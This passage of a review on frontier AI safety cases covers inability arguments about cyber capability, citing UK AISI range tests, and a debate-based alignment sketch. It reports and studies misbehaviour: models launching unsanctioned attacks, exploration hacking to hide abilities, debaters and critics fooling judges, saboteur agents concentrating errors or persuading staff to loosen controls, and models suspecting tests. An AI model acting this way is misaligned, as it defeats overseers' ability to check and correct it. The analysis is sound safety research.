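The objection is about substance as well as notation. All three items concern what the developer would do once a novel attack appeared, so at best they show that the damage would be limited. An explicit argument would have needed the premise that the developer could notice and stop an attack before it did serious harm. Goemans and colleagues themselves give reasons to doubt that premise: harm could spread faster than the monitors can react, companies have strong incentives not to withdraw a product, and nobody can effectively take an open-source model offline.

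### How much confidence the argument can give

The template treats every claim as simply true or false, which its authors admit is unrealistic. Suppose the argument needs eight claims to be true, and a reviewer considers each one 95% likely. If the claims are independent, the probability that they all hold is 0.95⁸, or about 66%. They probably aren't independent, since a careless team might both choose poor tasks and do too little elicitation. Depending on how much the errors overlap, the probability could be from 60% to 95%.

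Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, did a similar calculation on a small piece of this template, using an assurance method called Assurance 2.0. The piece had seven components, and to be 95% confident in the overall claim, they needed to be about 99.3% confident in each one. They got this result both by multiplying the probabilities and by adding up the doubts (seven doubts of 0.7% come to 4.9%). They expect such confidence to be very hard to reach, particularly for judgements about the future, and a complete safety case would have many more components.

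They point out that the figures assume independent claims that must all be true. A developer could do better by supporting the same claim with several different arguments, so that the claim could still stand if one failed. It could also make a weaker claim, such as that losses above a certain amount have less than a certain probability. That is much easier to be sure of than "no risk", although it would bring back the numerical limit that Goemans and colleagues wanted to avoid.

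To get the probabilities, Barrett and colleagues tried using language models in place of a panel of human experts. Other people can repeat this procedure and see how it reached its estimates, but the estimates can still be wrong. Barrett and colleagues found it difficult to quantify confidence, but thought it was worth trying because it can improve the safety case and show developers which doubts to tackle first.

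### Inability arguments in 2026

In its 2024 post, UK AISI called the template a good argument for systems with low enough abilities, but warned that confidence in it should fall as test scores approached the danger thresholds. Developers would then need arguments other than inability, for instance that their safeguards prevent misuse. Much the same forecast had appeared in Buhl's main 2024 paper.

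In spring 2026, UK AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete "The Last Ones", one of its attack simulations, after Claude Mythos Preview. Each model succeeded in three of ten attempts. The simulation has 32 steps and would take a human about 20 hours, according to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview also solved 73% of UK AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag tasks. No model could complete any of these tasks before April 2025. Expert is two tiers above apprentice on the template's scale, so a developer could hardly have argued that Mythos Preview was below the apprentice level.

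A developer could still have argued that its model couldn't help with attacks on well-defended targets. UK AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, and the model started with access to the network and wasn't penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. But this more limited argument can't use the template's shortcut, because once a model passes the easiest test, the developer has to examine the harder risk models one by one.

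By December the more limited argument had weakened too. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The two OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, so this test would not have refuted an inability argument about hardened networks for that model.

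Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the range took five months to build and that UK AISI had expected it to last much longer. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168 of computing, well within the several weeks and $1,000 that the template allows its amateur. Constantin mentions two caveats: there was a misconfiguration, and UK AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Ordinary users couldn't expect the same results with the safeguards on, but an inability argument has to hold without them, so the second caveat doesn't support such an argument.

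OpenAI had already stopped relying on inability for Astra. In August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the model had reached its "Critical" threshold, which is far above the apprentice level. When the developer has the burden of proof, that admission alone defeats an inability argument at that threshold. *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating in September and based the case for release on safeguards, including monitoring and restricted access to the most advanced cyber abilities. In tests that used jailbreaks to seek forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. UK AISI had predicted this move from inability to safeguards, which came less than two years after the template appeared.

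A company that publishes its model's weights can't easily make the same change, because users run the model on their own machines, where the company can't monitor them. Such a company needs an inability argument more than any other, but the argument is getting weaker for open-weight models too. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, completed "The Last Ones" in one of ten attempts. That result makes it harder to argue that the model couldn't help an amateur attack national infrastructure, although one success on a deliberately vulnerable network doesn't show that it could.

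UK AISI also predicted in 2024 that arguments from safeguards would keep relying on some inability, because a developer that guards only against human misuse still has to show that the model isn't capable enough to cause harm intentionally. This prediction has held up less well. OpenAI now treats unauthorised actions by the model itself as a separate route to severe harm. In OpenAI's tests, which tempted models to break into surrounding systems instead of doing their assigned task, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break in 56% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. But in UK AISI's simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did. OpenAI's result is therefore weak evidence that Astra will behave well in other settings.

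## Arguing that a capable model is honest: the sketch based on debate

Buhl's second worked example is an alignment argument, which a developer could use once its model is too capable for an inability argument. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) imagine a company that uses a slightly superhuman AI agent to do AI research. The agent could sabotage the work, for instance by reporting false results, and the staff who read its papers might not notice.

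The agent works in an isolated data centre on questions that would take a person one to three weeks to answer. After a fixed period, it sends back something like a research paper, and the company resets the data centre. Buhl and colleagues exclude questions that depend on value judgements because they expect human judges to be less biased about technical questions.

They call the document a sketch because much of the evidence it relies on doesn't exist yet. Writing it helped them see which missing results matter most. They conclude that the argument "is not strong with current techniques" and that developers will need much better techniques before they can rely on alignment arguments.

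### Why the case rests on training

Developers usually judge a model's intentions by putting it in tempting situations and watching what it does. This works badly if the model can tell that it's in a test. In December 2026, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. That doesn't prove the model behaved differently as a result, but good behaviour in such a test could now reflect either good intentions or a suspicion of being tested, and the test can't show which. Buhl co-authored the technical report behind this finding, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026). It concludes that many properties that help overseers catch bad behaviour are weakening, some faster than expected.

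The sketch therefore relies mainly on theory about training. Pfau (2025), in *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, describes this as a middle course between relying on tests alone, which can't cover every case in advance, and proving that a model follows a specification on every possible input, which seems out of reach. Pfau's team wants to prove that honest answers win a particular training game, and then to collect evidence that the model has learned to play it well.

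UK AISI posted a version of the sketch on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site, where a co-author added that safety cases in other industries include arguments about how a system works. The sketch partly answers the objection from Feakins and colleagues that AI safety cases concentrate on the point of deployment, because its argument depends on how the developer trains the model.

### Debate and the four claims

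Debate is a training game that addresses scalable oversight, the problem of giving accurate feedback on work that humans can't easily judge. If people reward answers that merely look right, the model learns to produce those. In the game, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, a second AI system looks for flaws in the first one's answer. A human judge decides which system is right, and training rewards the winner. The debaters keep narrowing their disagreement, so the judge only has to settle a small point.

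*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a computer program. One debater writes the code and the other claims that a certain function returns the wrong value. After a few exchanges, the dispute narrows to which version of a software library the company uses. The judge can look that up without understanding the rest of the code.

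Buhl and colleagues define honesty as giving correct answers, so the developer has to establish how often the model is wrong but not what its goals are. Their first claim is that training has reached an approximate global equilibrium, where neither debater could do much better with a different strategy. The second is that, at such an equilibrium, at most a small fraction ε′ of answers are wrong. The third is that continued training while the model is in use keeps the error rate below a slightly higher limit, ε. The fourth is that the company's set-up can tolerate errors at that rate.

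### Has the model learned to play well?

For the first claim, the developer would need to prove that good strategies exist and that a model could carry them out with realistic computing power, and to show that further training brings little improvement. Buhl and colleagues have only weak evidence that ordinary training can find these strategies. That evidence comes from games simple enough to write out as a table, and debate isn't one of them.

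Improvement might also stop because the model is deliberately underperforming. Training can't reinforce a strategy that a model never tries, so a debater could conceal a good counterargument by never using it. Two debaters could use this tactic, called exploration hacking, to protect each other's false claims. Buhl and colleagues point out that a debater loses reward by staying silent, but they also want an "exploration guarantee", meaning evidence that no untried strategy would have earned the model substantially more. One idea is to freeze one debater and keep training the other against it. If the frozen debater's reward barely falls, that is some evidence that it was already playing as well as it could.

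Nobody knows how to get a robust guarantee, and Buhl and colleagues call this a major gap. A commenter on the forum thought they had left most of the alignment problem to this missing guarantee. A model might know a password that humans could check but that it would never produce by chance during training. To rule out such secrets, a developer would have to make the model reveal everything it knows that people can verify, which may be almost as hard as aligning it.

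The objection is strongest against a worst-case guarantee. The same commenter thought that developers could handle some kinds of exploration hacking at some levels of ability, and that might be enough for a narrow research setting. But the commenter also expected debaters to keep improving with more training, which would make it hard for a developer to know when the debaters were good enough.

### Are the winning answers true?

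Humans can't judge the answers, so they can't check the second claim by grading them. Buhl and colleagues instead compare debate with an ideal but infeasible process that would set out every possible argument and counterargument and ask a human judge about the end of every branch. A real debate follows one branch, but good debaters choose their moves by anticipating what would happen on the others. Similarly, a single game of Go between strong players is evidence about which moves were best.

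The developer then has to show that the real debate gives nearly the same answers as the ideal one, and that the ideal debate's answers are mostly true.

The main threat to the first step is an obfuscated argument, which contains a flaw that neither debater can find. For example, a computer can quickly establish that a very large number isn't prime, but there is no known fast way to find its factors. A dishonest debater can claim that such a number is prime, divide the possible factors into ten ranges, and assert that no range contains a factor. Its opponent can tell that this is false, but has to pick a range that contains a factor and can't identify one. Whichever range the opponent picks, the dishonest debater divides it into ten again.

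Prover-estimator debate removes the need to find the flaw. One system, the prover, breaks the question into subclaims, and the other, the estimator, assigns probabilities to them. The prover then has to pick one of these probabilities and mark it as too high or too low.

Suppose exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor and neither system knows which. The estimator can give each range a 90% chance of containing no factor, while maintaining that they can't all be empty. If the prover picks a range at random and bets that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so on average it gains nothing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator with computing power comparable to the prover's can, on average, defend itself like this against any dishonest prover. The proof requires each step to have only a few subclaims, because the computation the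 estimator needs grows exponentially with their number.

An honest prover can also lose under this protocol if small changes in the probabilities of its subclaims would overturn its conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require arguments to be stable. If two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, that conclusion can hold even if some of them turn out to be seriously flawed, whereas a single false step can invalidate a mathematical proof. The protocol rejects unstable arguments, which makes the system less useful but no less safe. Buhl and colleagues left the evidence for stability blank in their sketch, and it remains unclear how many real research questions would have stable arguments.

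The prover-estimator paper appeared a month after the sketch, which had relied on it as forthcoming work. An early version had an error in its main theorem, caused by its definition of stability. Three researchers found and fixed the error, and they are listed as authors on the July 2026 version. A developer would offer a proof like this as central evidence for the second claim, so reviewers of a safety case would have to check the mathematics as well as the test results.

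### The judges

Even a correct proof assumes that the judge gets the last small question right. Random mistakes should average out during training, but a model can learn to exploit a mistake that judges make consistently. For most debates the judge would be another AI model imitating a human, so the developer would have to show both that people judge well and that the model imitates them accurately. Buhl and colleagues expect this to be one of the most challenging parts of the case.

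Good judges might not be enough either. A debater could use a word in different senses in two subclaims, and a judge who saw only one subclaim wouldn't notice. Some truths may also be hard to defend step by step, such as an experienced researcher's sense of which experiment is worth running.

A forum commenter worried that debaters would push judges towards unfamiliar questions, where people reason slowly and are prone to accept bad arguments. One of the paper's authors broadly agreed and proposed protocols that report uncertainty when the questions become too unfamiliar, but conceded that the method wouldn't be competitive if too many important questions fell into that category.

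In the experiments Buhl and colleagues reviewed in 2025, debate helped judges when the debaters had information that the judge lacked, such as a text to read, but didn't reliably help otherwise. This is a problem for the sketch, which assumes that the debaters are more skilled than the judge but not that they have extra information.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence. The researchers trained a Gemini model to solve competition-style mathematics problems, using a weaker Gemini model as the judge. In one version the judge saw only the solution. In the other it also saw a critique from a second copy of the model, which earned more reward when the judge rejected the solution. Without the critic, the model learned to fool the judge, and its accuracy fell even as its reward rose. With the critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%,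 compared with 72.6% without it, and then held up through much more training. Training with the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without the critic and training with the correct answers.

The gain in accuracy is small, and the lasting resistance to cheating matters more for a safety case, because a developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training. But the critic also learned to cheat. In early trials without a word limit, its critiques grew longer and it won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. A limit of up to 150 words solved this but kept some useful explanations from the judge. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably teach the players to fool the judge unless developers restrict them. They tested a simple exchange of solution and critique on problems with checkable answers, which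 is very different from prover-estimator debate on open research questions.

Other recent work also suggests that the choice of judge matters a great deal. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found what its title states, which complicates a plan that uses AI models in place of human judges. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) is more encouraging about weak AI judges, but it cites a 2025 comparison of four oversight games in which every method did worse as the system under oversight grew stronger, although debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in skill.

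### Errors while the model is in use

For the third claim, debaters argue over every answer and action after the agent is deployed, and the developer retrains it at regular intervals. This is meant to catch changes in behaviour when the questions change, or when an agent that only pretended to be honest during training stops pretending. The developer would have to show that it retrains often enough and updates every copy. It would also need some assurance that the agent can't interfere with the process.

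Retraining comes after the mistake, so this only makes sense in a low-stakes context, where a small number of bad decisions can do only a small amount of damage. Buhl and colleagues express the idea as a regret bound, a limit on how much worse the system does in total than an aligned one would:

O(ρk√T + ρε′T)

Here ρ is the largest loss that any single decision can cause, k is the delay before retraining, counted in decisions, and T is the total number of decisions. As before, ε′ is the fraction of wrong answers at equilibrium. The O means that the formula leaves out constant factors. The first term covers the losses while retraining catches up with changes in behaviour, and the second covers errors that debate fails to prevent.

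Suppose the company retrains after every decision (k = 1) and the error rate is 0.001. Ignoring constants, the first term is 100ρ after 10,000 decisions and the second, which depends on the error rate, is only 10ρ. Both equal 1,000ρ after a million decisions, and after 100 million the second is ten times as large as the first. More frequent retraining won't reduce the second term. A company that wants to use the agent for longer has to reduce the error rate or the harm that each error can do.

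The fourth claim is that the remaining errors can't add up to serious sabotage in one run. Buhl and colleagues assume that every error is as harmful as it could be, as if the agent were a highly competent saboteur. They then argue that serious sabotage would still take more bad actions than the agent can take in that run.

An agent that takes 1,000 actions per run with an error rate of 0.1% makes one error per run on average. If sabotage takes ten bad actions and errors are independent, the chance that a run contains enough errors for sabotage is about 1 in 10 million. But the average would be the same if the agent made 100 errors in one run out of 100 and none in the others, and that one run would have far more than ten. If we know only the average, the chance of ten or more errors in a run could be as high as 1 in 10.

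A saboteur would have good reason to concentrate its errors, so a developer that assumes the worst about the agent can't also assume that its errors are independent. The developer needs a limit on errors within each run. Buhl and colleagues add a further check, in which a version of the model debates the finished paper several times and the developer uses the paper only if it passes every time. This helps less if the same misleading argument works in every debate. Resetting the data centre should stop errors from building up across runs, though Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that copies of the same model might coordinate without communicating.

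One author agreed on the forum that the fourth claim is "the weakest part" of the sketch. They had spent less time on it because they eventually want an argument for high-stakes contexts. The author also accepted that the set-up might break down, for instance if the agent persuaded staff to relax it.

### Higher stakes and automated research

When one bad decision could be disastrous, the third and fourth claims fail. Buhl and colleagues hope to check candidate actions before the agent takes any of them, and to reduce the risk further by generating many candidates. They think this might repair the third claim but only part of the fourth.

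They also hope that evidence for the first two claims will carry over. A method for finding situations where a model would behave badly could help developers create training data that closely resembles real use. If a developer could prove that errors were rare, Buhl and colleagues would see that as substantial reason to think the model wasn't egregiously misaligned, perhaps because human judges are less likely to miss the most serious errors. This view is much more optimistic than their assumption under the fourth claim, and they say they are far from confident in either approach.

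The sketch became the basis for the alignment part of UK AISI's research agenda. The institute also supports outside work through a fund it runs with other governments, companies and charities. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, the first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 alignment projects, with grants of up to £1 million. Applications are now closed, and the institute said it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026.

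In 2025 Buhl and colleagues thought a debate-trained agent might be best used for alignment research, which could make later and more dangerous systems safe. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) are more doubtful. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, they argue that AI researchers could produce a convincing but badly mistaken safety case even if none of them were trying to deceive anyone. Training on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice, and AI systems may also make mistakes that don't resemble human ones. Other sciences correct many of their errors by trying ideas out, but a company that wrongly concludes a powerful system is safe may not get a chance to correct its mistake.

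Combining the results is difficult too. The 2025 sketch suggested that several independent arguments might together make a decent safety case even if each was flawed. Bowkis and colleagues explain why that independence may be hard to find. If the same model runs 50 experiments, the experiments may share a mistaken assumption, and a reviewer who counts them as 50 separate pieces of evidence will be far too confident. Every result could be correct and the conclusion could still be wrong. Bowkis and colleagues warn that debate may not solve this, because existing protocols have no good way to combine correlated evidence.
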